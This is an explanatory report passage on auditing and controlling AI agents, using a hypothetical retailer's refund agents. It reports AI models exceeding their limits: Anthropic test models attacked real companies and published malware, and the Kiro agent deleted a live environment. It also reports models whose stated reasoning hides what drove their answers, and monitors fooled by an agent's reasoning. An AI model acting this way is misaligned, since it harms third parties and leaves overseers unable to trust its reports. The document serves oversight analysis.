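Even so, in the experiment with 1,053 testers, the AI check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it would have allowed.

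Suppose an AI reviewer performed as well on refunds as Anthropic's did on staff's coding actions, and the agents got one request in 1,000 wrong. Out of a day's 60,000 requests, the reviewer would flag about 50 of the 60 errors and about 240 correct decisions. Three people with 18 hours between them could then spend nearly four minutes on each flagged case. About one flagged case in six would be a real error, which should help them stay attentive. About ten errors a day would still get through. Refunds may be easier or harder to judge than shell commands, so the retailer would need to measure its own rates. But the gain in coverage is large enough that it would still be substantial if the reviewer did a good deal worse on refunds.

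Nadella warns about one opaque model monitoring another, which he calls "nested black boxes", and argues that no model should be responsible for verifying its own work. In Anthropic's arrangement, one Claude model reviews actions proposed by another, so the warning applies and the review comes close to self-verification. The calculation above assumes that the reviewer spots the refund agents' mistakes at least as reliably as it spots other mistakes. If both models misread a new returns policy in the same way, the reviewer would approve every resulting overpayment. A reviewer from a different developer would reduce this risk without removing it, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

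People's reasoning is hard to inspect too. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of those who missed a defect felt sure that their code was right. The retailer can at least test an AI reviewer on thousands of old cases and publish its miss rate, while human reviewers would need months to get through that many. An AI reviewer's opacity matters more when a customer disputes a particular decision. A supervisor who examined the case can explain what persuaded them, and an ombudsman can question any mistakes in that reasoning. A model can also give a reason when asked, but that reason may not be what produced its decision.

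Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The retailer's nearest equivalent is a change to the refund rules, which affects all 200 agents and happens rarely enough for someone to spend an afternoon reviewing each one.

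## What can a central record prove, and to whom?

Six months after the £180 coat refund, an auditor asks the retailer whether a supervisor approved it. The supervisor has left the company, so the only evidence is the entry the mediator stored under R-20417. How much that entry can prove depends on what the retailer chose to record and who has controlled the record since.

### Five conditions for a usable record

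Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action.

| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | How the coat refund's record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What the agent did | The log shows a call to the refund tool but not the amount |
| Coverage of the whole run | What happened before and after, including refusals, retries and approvals | The log omits two earlier attempts that the mediator blocked |
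| Checkable policies | Whether the action complied with each rule | The log omits the policy version, so nobody knows which limit applied |
| Attribution of responsibility | Which agents and people were behind the action | The log names the payments agent but not the refund agent that instructed it |
| Integrity of evidence | Whether anyone has altered the record | An administrator can change the approver's name without leaving a trace |

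Coverage is the share of actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the share of the details needed to reconstruct each action that the record keeps. If a log lists all 60,000 of a day's requests but keeps only two of the four details needed for each one, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 50%. A dashboard that counts logged events would not show that half the details are missing.

A record can meet any four of the five conditions and still fail the fifth. None of the earlier work that Nian and colleagues reviewed met all five, and integrity and coverage of the whole run were the most neglected. Nian and colleagues have not yet done a complete audit of a deployed system themselves.

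Their figures on public software are weak evidence. Their scanner reported 617 security problems in six open-source agent projects and rated 44% of them critical, but a security flaw is only an indirect sign of a poor record. A later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and classed 90% of its 680 findings as likely false alarms.

### What happens if the record omits the approver

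The retailer's policy requires a supervisor to approve any refund between £100 and £500. To check the coat refund against that rule, the auditor needs to know the amount and who approved it. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every entry that could supply it, the record cannot show whether anyone broke the rule, and the verdict is "undecidable".

Let *F* be the set of fields the rule needs and *R* the set of fields that survive in the relevant entries. The auditor can decide the question only if *F* ⊆ *R*, meaning every field in *F* is also in *R*. For the coat, *F* = {amount, approver}. If *R* contains the amount, card, time, order number and all the customer's messages, but not the approver, the condition fails.

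In one version of that afternoon, a supervisor reads the case and approves the refund after three minutes. In another, a faulty setting releases the refund after three minutes without anyone looking at the case. If the mediator logs "released after three minutes" both times, the entries are identical, and no analysis can tell them apart, however many more entries are collected in the same format.

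The auditor might still find the answer outside the record, for example in the supervisor's email. The result also covers only rules that a machine can check against recorded fields. An instruction not to reveal anything that could identify another customer depends too much on context, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules for future research.

They describe their proof as "not a deep result", but it means the retailer has to work out what an auditor might ask before it chooses what to store, because it cannot later recover a field that left no trace. The rule here requires a supervisor's approval, so recording "approved: yes" would not be enough. The record needs the approver's identity and their role on that day.

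### Who was behind the action, and why it happened

Mediators such as Aegis tend to miss part of the delegation chain, which can include the person who started it. Suppose a manager tells a planning agent to clear a backlog of complaints. The planning agent passes the work to a refund agent, which passes the payment to a payments agent. A log that names only the payments agent identifies the software that sent the money but not the manager who requested the work. Nian and colleagues count attribution as complete only if the record leads back to the person or system that started the work. Where several agents jointly shaped the result, the auditor has to reconstruct a network instead of a chain.

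The agent may also log an explanation of its decision, such as "the coat shows signs of wear". This is useful for establishing what the agent told its supervisors, but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic gave a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hints to the answers of test questions. When the model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

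Newer models may explain their decisions more accurately, but a better test is for an auditor to change one detail of the customer's message, run the agent many times on both versions and compare the decisions. This only works if the retailer has kept the original input, the agent's instructions and the exact model, which few people would think of as part of a log.

### Recovering evidence when the log is missing

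Text often gets separated from the system that produced it. For example, three agents might write a reply to a complaint together, and the customer forwards it to an ombudsman with no log attached. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a signature in the text itself. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the odds of each word it might write next. An auditor who holds all the keys can score each passage against them, find the agent whose key fits best, and locate where one agent's text ends and another's begins.

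Nian and colleagues report that, in groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. It also recovered much of the order of the agents' passages, with similarity scores of 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1.

Finding the agent at fault was much harder. The method was 21.5% to 24.5% accurate on transcripts of failed tasks with the agents' names removed, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives tested. An ombudsman who relied on it would blame the wrong agent about three times in four.

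The method also requires somebody to build the signal into every agent beforehand and give a trusted auditor the keys. The tests covered text that had lost its names or passage boundaries, but not deliberate attempts to remove the signal. The method traces only text, so it could help to show which agent wrote that a refund was on its way, but not whether the money left the account or whether a supervisor approved the refund.

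### How hard the record is to alter

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on four levels.

| Level | Protection | How someone could change the approver's name |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing reveals edits | Edit the entry |
| 1: append-only | The system prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries, but does not cryptographically protect their contents | Get around the system's restrictions, after which nothing in the entry reveals the change |
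| 2: hash-chained | Each entry is linked to the previous one by a digital fingerprint | Edit the entry and recalculate every later fingerprint |
| 3: signed | A digital signature lets outsiders check the entries | Do the same and sign the result with the secret key |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from an entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing one letter of the approver's name in the coat refund entry changes that entry's fingerprint and every later one. Aegis reaches level 3.

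The scale does not account for who holds the signing key. If the retailer controls both the database and the key, someone with access to both could change the approver's name, recalculate the chain and sign it again. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge this weakness in their own product. Outsiders can detect such a rewrite only if one of them kept an earlier copy. Signatures added later don't solve the problem either, because they cannot show that the record was accurate before someone signed it.

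Valid signatures do not show that a record is complete. If the retailer hands over 59,999 properly signed entries from a day with 60,000 requests, every signature will pass. Oswal and Cadeddu recommend that an export be marked as complete or incomplete, and as incomplete if the system cannot determine which. They admit they originally got this wrong.

Nor can a signature make a false entry true. If a faulty mediator records an approval that nobody gave, the signature protects the error.

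### How the Post Office used its ledger against branch managers

The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when one side of a dispute controls the record. In 1999, Post Office branches began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran the branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash they should have. If they had less, the Post Office demanded the difference and often accused them of theft or false accounting. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions.

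Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, disputed a shortfall of about £26,000, and the Post Office sued him. In 2007 the High Court held that he had to prove the accounts wrong because he had signed them. He had no lawyer at the trial and could not inspect Fujitsu's fault records. The judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly, and an order to pay £321,000 in costs bankrupted Castleton.

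Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, had lawyers and an expert at her 2010 criminal trial over a shortfall of about £74,000. Shortly before the trial, a Post Office lawyer received a note about a Horizon bug that caused discrepancies in branch accounts. The Post Office did not disclose it to the defence. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

The courts changed course after about 550 sub-postmasters sued together in Bates v Post Office. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that the original version was "not remotely robust". In Hamilton v Post Office (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by insisting that Horizon was reliable. The first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published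 in July 2025, concluded that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

The inquiry also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. In 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the remaining convictions without waiting for individual appeals. By October 2025 officials had identified 611 people whose convictions the Act had quashed, according to a summary of Davies-Jones (2026), *Letter from the Minister for Victims*. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the compensation process as slow and adversarial.

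### Remote access to branch accounts

For years the Post Office denied that anyone outside a branch could change that branch's accounts. Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Some inserted transactions would have looked as though the sub-postmaster had entered them.

Horizon therefore failed the attribution condition in the most damaging way, because a record that named nobody would have raised more doubts. Fujitsu's archive did have digital seals to reveal later changes, but if a bug or an engineer created a false transaction before archiving, the seal would still be valid.

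Among the retailer's staff, the supervisors are most like the sub-postmasters. Suppose the record shows that a supervisor approved a fraudulent £480 refund, and she insists that she never saw it. She would need information that belongs to the company accusing her: who else could use her login, whether anyone could enter approvals from outside the review screen, and whether the mediator had recorded false approvals before.

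### The presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until Parliament repealed it, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party relying on a computer's output to show that the computer was working properly. New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025) dates the present presumption from 2000.

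It is debatable how much the presumption contributed to the scandal. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the campaigning website Post Office Scandal, notes that apparently nobody ever cited the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. According to DIGIT, the government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. Castleton's case partly supports this view, since he had to disprove the accounts because he had signed them.

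The presumption still makes secrecy more effective, because a defendant needs evidence of a fault to overcome it. Whoever runs the computer usually has that evidence.

Reform has been slow. A government call for evidence ran from January to April 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Under her proposal, computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot pointed out that France, Germany and India set stricter requirements and that their criminal courts still function. Chakrabarti withdrew the proposal after the minister offered changes to court rules and guidance for prosecutors.

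The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) show why officials hesitated. Members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof, in every case involving a computer, that the computer was working. They approved narrower draft changes for ministers to discuss with interested peers. These were meant to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting computer evidence. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made in June, left the relevant part unchanged.

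The American federal courts have been cautious too. Their proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability tests for expert witnesses to some machine-generated evidence. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended more study and no action yet.

The committee has a point about cost, since nearly every case now involves a phone record or a timestamp, and most are accurate. But a court could require more from the party that controls a disputed system without making everyone prove that their phone works. The English changes concern criminal trials, so they would not help a customer suing the retailer over a refund. Arbuthnot asked the minister to consider the civil courts as well.

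### Using records to defend and to challenge

In the same debate, also on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could argue their case without proper access to the system behind the evidence. A reliable record does not solve this problem if only the organisation can search it.

The retailer can defend itself by selecting the records of limits, approvals and blocked payments that help its case. A customer challenging a refusal needs different records: known faults in the refund agent, changes to the returns policy, and decisions on similar claims. In Bates v Post Office, Fujitsu's log of known errors was one of the most important pieces of evidence, and the Post Office initially resisted disclosing it.

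People affected by a fault also need to know about one another. Each sub-postmaster could see only one branch's accounts, and helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had a problem. If the refund agents misread a new policy and reject 300 valid claims, each customer will see only their own refusal. An ombudsman who could search every refusal under that policy might find the pattern in an afternoon.

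An ombudsman also needs a rule for missing records. If the retailer never stored who approved or refused a claim, the ombudsman could draw an inference against it, as the tribunal did against Air Canada. Otherwise the retailer would benefit from keeping poor records. Such an inference would be harsh on a small shop that lost its data in a fire, so the ombudsman should let the business explain the gap.

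Sometimes the organisation has almost no record. Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, accounting software that came on floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office said it had no information on Capture when he first raised concerns about the software. Campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. By March 2026 the first Capture conviction was going to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

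### Outside custody and independent audit

The retailer could make its record much harder to rewrite by sending an outsider the last fingerprint in the chain every evening. With a standard method such as SHA-256, each fingerprint is 32 bytes and reveals nothing about any customer. If someone later changed the approver of the coat refund, that evening's fingerprint would no longer match the outsider's copy. Changes made before the fingerprint was sent would go undetected, so sending one every few minutes would be safer.

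This protects entries only after the mediator has written them. An auditor needs evidence from elsewhere to test whether they were true in the first place. The bank can confirm that £180 reached the customer's card, and the building's access system might show that the supervisor was at work.

Oswal and Cadeddu let their customers export records and verify them with an independent tool, without relying on Aurite AI's own systems. Those customers are companies that use agents, so a retailer can use the tool to check Aurite AI, but a shopper still depends on the retailer to share the export.

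An independent auditor also needs protection from the organisation it is auditing. The Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012, under pressure from MPs. In its 2013 interim report, Second Sight disclosed that bugs had affected 76 branches. The firm later complained that the Post Office was withholding documents, and the Post Office ended the firm's contract in 2015. An auditor of the retailer's agents should be able to choose its own sample, inspect the systems that create the records and report to someone other than the managers who hired it.

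A customer does not need access to the whole archive, so the retailer could give them only the entry for their own case. The ombudsman could have wider access to fault reports and other customers' cases, and a duty to keep them confidential. Data-protection law already entitles people to a copy of their own personal data, but not normally to a list of software faults.

### What the record costs in privacy

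At 60,000 requests a day, the retailer collects nearly 22 million records a year. To reconstruct decisions, it may need to keep customers' messages, which can mention an illness, a divorce or a death. A thief or a curious employee would find all of this in one place.

Staff lose privacy as well. The record shows how long each reviewer spent on every case and how often they disagreed with an agent. Managers could use it to find overworked teams or to discipline the slowest person. If reviewers fear discipline, they have a reason to approve quickly, and the record becomes weaker evidence that anyone checked.

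Collecting less information can make a dispute impossible to settle. When an agent attempts an action that nobody has defined, Oswal and Cadeddu's system stores the names of the fields but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. The retailer would learn that an agent tried to issue store credit with an "amount" and a "recipient", but not how much or to whom. If a customer claimed that the agent had promised them £50, the record could not settle the dispute.

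One compromise is to keep sensitive values in a separate store and put only their fingerprints in the main record. The retailer would have to combine each value with a long random number before fingerprinting it, since otherwise anyone could identify a refund amount by trying every likely sum. If the customer later produced their own copy of the message and the retailer still had the random number, an auditor could check whether the copy matched the fingerprint. Nian and colleagues consider such techniques plausible but have not shown that the techniques preserve enough detail for an audit.

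The retailer also has to decide when to delete the values. Customers in England generally have six years to sue for breach of contract, and after six years the archive would hold about 131 million records. Deleting the messages behind refused claims after a month would protect thousands of people who never complain, but it would also destroy the evidence a customer would need if they discovered a year later that the agent was wrong.

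## What happens when the mediator fails or is taken over?

The mediator checks the refund agents' actions and also writes the record of them, so a single fault can deprive the retailer of both its control over the agents and its evidence of what they did. How much it loses depends on what went wrong.

| Failure | Example at the retailer | Likely harm | What the retailer can still explain |
|---|---|---|---|
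| Outage | The mediator stops answering at noon | Refunds stop, or go out unchecked | Almost everything if the agents stopped; little if they carried on without a record |
| Wrong rule | Someone enters a limit of £1,000 instead of £100 | All 200 agents apply the wrong limit | Most of it, because the record includes the rule and its version |
| Misconfigured boundary | An engineer connects a test agent to the live payment system | Real money leaves during what staff believe is a test | What the agent did, once somebody realises that the "test" payments were real |
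| Compromise | A thief takes control of the mediator | The thief can do anything the mediator can authorise | Possibly nothing, because the thief may have written false entries |
| Unregistered agent | A shop manager runs an agent under her own login | No check applies to the agent | Only that the manager's account was active |

### Twenty checks or one

Suppose the retailer has 20 regional units, each running ten of the refund agents. Each unit could run its own check, or all 20 could share one. Assume any check has a 1% chance each year of a serious rule error. With separate checks, the expected number of failing units is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year. With a shared check, there is a 1% chance that all 20 fail, so the expected number is also 0.2.

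| | 20 independent checks | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failing units a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one unit fails | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 fail together | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1% |

If each failing unit costs £50,000, the retailer loses an average of £10,000 a year with either separate checks or a shared one, but the worst years are very different. A retailer that could survive a loss of £500,000 would be safe in practice with separate checks. With a shared check, it would have a 1% chance each year of losing £1 million and going out of business.

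Real checks are less independent than this calculation assumes. The 20 units might buy the same software or copy one another's rules, and could then fail together. A central team may also make fewer mistakes, because it maintains one set of rules instead of 20. If it halved the chance of an error, the expected number of failing units would drop to 0.1, although each error would still affect all 20.

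A shared error can be harder to spot. If one unit pays out twice as much per refund as the other 19, somebody will ask why, but when all 20 make the same mistake, no unit stands out. Errors that permit too much are especially hard to notice, since few customers complain about a generous limit. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a similar problem with the settings that determine how much of a request their mediator can read. Exposing a field by mistake causes no refusals, so nothing draws attention to it.

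Once somebody finds the error, the shared check makes it easier to fix. The retailer can search a single record for all the refunds decided under the wrong version of the rule, correct the rule once and contact everyone affected. With 20 separate sets of logs, it might never find every case.

### Blocking or permitting during an outage

When the mediator stops responding, the software around each agent must either block new requests or let them through. An hour's outage affects about 2,500 of the retailer's requests. If the software blocks them, the customers wait, but if it lets them through, about 50 refunds that the policy would have escalated go out without review.

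On those figures, letting agents carry on during an outage would probably do little harm if the fault were random and the hour ordinary. But a thief who knew this was the policy could remove every check by crashing the mediator. Faulty agents might also overload the mediator just when the retailer most needs it. Oswal and Cadeddu favour blocking, because otherwise the system's guarantees hold "only when nothing is wrong". They accept that the mediator must then be as reliable as the most critical agent that depends on it. A mediator that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year, enough to delay about 22,000 refund requests.

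Agents can prolong an outage. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that a person who gets a refusal reads the error and stops, while an agent tends to keep retrying. If 200 agents retried at once, they could overload the mediator as it came back, so the retailer should make them wait longer after each failed attempt.

Blocking is also the wrong default for some actions. An agent that withdraws unsafe food from sale should keep working even if the mediator stops. The retailer could choose a default for each type of action, letting refunds under £20 continue up to a fixed total while holding larger refunds and any email with an attachment. The agents' own software would have to log what they did while the mediator was down. Otherwise the retailer could not justify or fully reconstruct an hour of payments.

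Some outages go unnoticed. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that a verifier in their own system checked nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. The status display treated an absence of errors as a sign of health, but a disconnected component produces no errors. The retailer could guard against this by submitting a fake £10,000 refund every few minutes and raising an alarm if the mediator doesn't block it.

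### Anthropic's tests on the real internet

While testing its Claude models, Anthropic relied on a barrier to the internet that was not in place. The exercises required a model to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, had left them connected.

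*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic found in July after checking 141,006 test runs. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

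Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could reconstruct each attack in detail, but it had trouble finding all the attacks. Its first search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a batch of transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth incident, dating from January, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incidents as serious.

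Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. In a fuller assessment that September, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour until the evidence that the internet was real became unambiguous. The research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real target, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

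The open connection and the break-ins are well established. How much the models were to blame is less certain, because Anthropic found no single cause in their training and both accounts come from the company that built them. METR has agreed to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff. A closed boundary would have prevented these four incidents, as Anthropic says, but it cannot be used for tests that need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

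A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can inherit its mistakes. Anthropic found that one set of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. This supports the decision to hide the agent's explanations from the AI reviewer in Claude Code. However, Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would still have blocked only two of the three main incidents.

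### The compromise of LiteLLM

Many organisations use LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, to connect their software to AI models from different suppliers. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* reports 95 million downloads in one month. Such a gateway is an attractive target because it needs keys to every model it connects to, and the machine it runs on may hold other passwords too.

On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two versions of LiteLLM containing code that stole credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attacker bypassed the normal release process and uploaded them directly to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. LiteLLM suspects that the break-in began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its releases. According to the security company Trend Micro, people noticed the attack because a bug in the malicious code crashed their machines. A more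 careful attacker might have collected credentials for much longer.

Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* says PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, about three hours after the upload. A company that installed LiteLLM at noon would have been exposed only on the second account. Despite its shorter estimate, LiteLLM warns anyone who installed or upgraded before 16:00 that they may be affected.

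A company can usually find out whether it installed a bad version, but it is harder to find out what a thief later did with the stolen keys, because they work the same for the thief as for the company. The mediator's record of the thief's activity would be what Oswal and Cadeddu call "an accurate account of a compromised thing behaving legitimately". LiteLLM therefore told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised.

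### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to the initial findings Binance (2026) published five days later, an engineer had downloaded a tampered developer tool in June. Binance noticed, replaced the engineer's computer and reset the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets. In September they used a fake job interview to infect a second engineer's computer. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that on 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two wallet developers' systems.

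Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to instruct the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. These instructions bypassed the normal withdrawal process, and five wallets sent out 233 million of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had also created permissions on the blockchain that worked without Binance's withdrawal system. The last unauthorised transfer went through almost four hours after the first.

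The FBI blames North Korea, which denies involvement. How much the AI tool mattered is also debatable. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that using the victim's own AI was the only new part of the attack, and that no other step needed a model. Constantin writes in the opening summary that the attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, but the detailed timeline attributes the final step to stolen credentials and a malicious script. The tool seems to have helped the thieves reach the right people's computers, so calling this a theft by an AI agent would overstate the tool's role.

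Binance is keeping some technical details confidential to avoid helping other attackers, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the tool had more access than it needed. Binance has promised to cover customers' losses and is hiring independent firms to review its findings. Until those firms report, customers have to rely mostly on Binance's own account of how the money was stolen.

### Agents the registry does not list

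A shop manager might set up an agent to answer suppliers' emails and give it her own login. If the agent agrees to a bad contract, the retailer will search the agent registry, find no such agent and conclude that the manager wrote the email herself. The retailer could then confidently give a court a false account, because everyone assumed the registry was complete.

Stricter registration can make this more common. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that if a person has to register every agent before it can act, staff will skip the step or run agents outside the system to avoid the delay. The retailer could reduce the temptation by keeping registration of low-risk agents to a few minutes.

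The organisation would still need to look for unregistered agents. Oswal and Cadeddu's proposed comparison of code, running software and credentials should help it decide which discrepancies to investigate first. Code for an agent that nobody runs is harmless, but a running program that holds a valid credential and matches no known code is much more worrying.

### Limiting the damage

Keeping credentials in a separate system reduces what a thief can steal. If the mediator can use the payment key through that system but cannot read it, malicious code like that in LiteLLM could not copy the key from the mediator. A thief who controlled the mediator could still request payments. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued the day after the theft, reported no evidence that a private key had leaked, because the attackers had used the signing service instead.

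Separate custody can also slow the response. Binance had split control of one wallet's key so that no complete key existed to steal, but its staff had no single key to cancel the attackers' permissions and had to develop a special procedure during the theft. The retailer should work out and rehearse its own procedure in advance.

A stop control has to work even when the mediator does not. Oswal and Cadeddu's off switch works through the mediator, so a thief who had taken over the mediator could ignore it. The retailer's finance director could arrange for the bank to freeze the refund account after a phone call. An unnecessary freeze would only delay refunds, which is better than risking a runaway fault. The freeze must also cover every route by which money can leave, since Binance's suspension of withdrawals failed to cover them all.

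Staging changes is the most direct way to limit shared rule errors. Suppose the retailer tries each new rule in one unit for a day, and the trial reveals four out of five serious errors. The chance that all 20 units fail together drops from 1% a year to 0.2%. The expected number of failing units a year becomes 0.01 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20) = 0.048, about a quarter of the figure for separate checks. A one-day trial will catch fewer of the errors that let too much through unnoticed, so rules that loosen a limit should have a longer trial. Emergency restrictions may have to skip the trial.

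The same caution applies to software updates. LiteLLM users who had pinned an earlier version escaped the malicious releases, and waiting a day to update would have protected everyone else. Delaying every update is risky, though, because some updates close holes that attackers already know about. Staging also means running two versions at once, which Knight Capital did by accident, so the version number in each record matters even more.

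A second check at the payment system is probably the best protection for refunds. The payment system could reject any refund that exceeds the purchase price or repeats an earlier one, even if the mediator has approved it. It could also enforce the £3 million daily stop. These limits would still apply during an outage, to a hijacked mediator, or to an unregistered agent with a borrowed login. But the payment system must take its purchase data from somewhere other than the mediator and keep its own limits, or one wrong entry could defeat both checks. Like a limit on totals, this check gives much less protection for emails.

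When these measures fail, the people harmed may not know they have anything to complain about. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the break-ins. Anthropic contacted them three days after finding the incidents and published its account three days after that. Nadella argues for promptly telling those affected, as Anthropic did, and explaining which controls failed. Anthropic's experience suggests publishing the known facts quickly but waiting for better evidence before naming a cause.

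An organisation can disclose only what its staff report. Segal points out that an employee who picks up malware during a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but he recommends promising in advance not to punish anyone for such a report. The retailer could make the same promise to the shop manager with the unregistered agent.

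## Who takes the blame when a mediated agent causes harm?

Employees are more likely to report a problem if they expect fair treatment, so it matters whom the organisation blames. In December 2025 an AI coding agent was involved in an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Amazon and people familiar with the incident have given different accounts of who or what was at fault.

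### Two accounts of the AWS interruption

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" on which the service ran, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The service was interrupted for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this outage and a second one involving an AI tool were "small but entirely foreseeable".

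Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions. Customers use the service to track their cloud spending, and Amazon said none had asked about the interruption. It called the claim of a second AWS event entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

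Both accounts of the December interruption could be true, because Amazon explained why the environment could be deleted, while the newspaper described what chose to delete it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon is right that any tool with the same access could have done the same damage, but an engineer would presumably have hesitated before deleting a live system.

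AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but no one did in this case. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Kiro's request would normally go to the engineer running it, so it could not replace a colleague's review. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

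### The disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. In *Proceed with caution*, Rogelberg (2026) relays a Financial Times report about an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's technology. Junior and mid-level engineers would reportedly need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

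Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

Amazon's internal documents suggest the company was more worried about AI than its public statements implied. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a briefing for the weekly technology meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Treadwell also wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider,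 reported a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two reviews before engineers changed any of 335 critical systems. If that rule applied to all changes, Amazon could have tightened its reviews without adding an AI-specific rule. It remains unclear whether Amazon ever adopted the reported sign-off rule.

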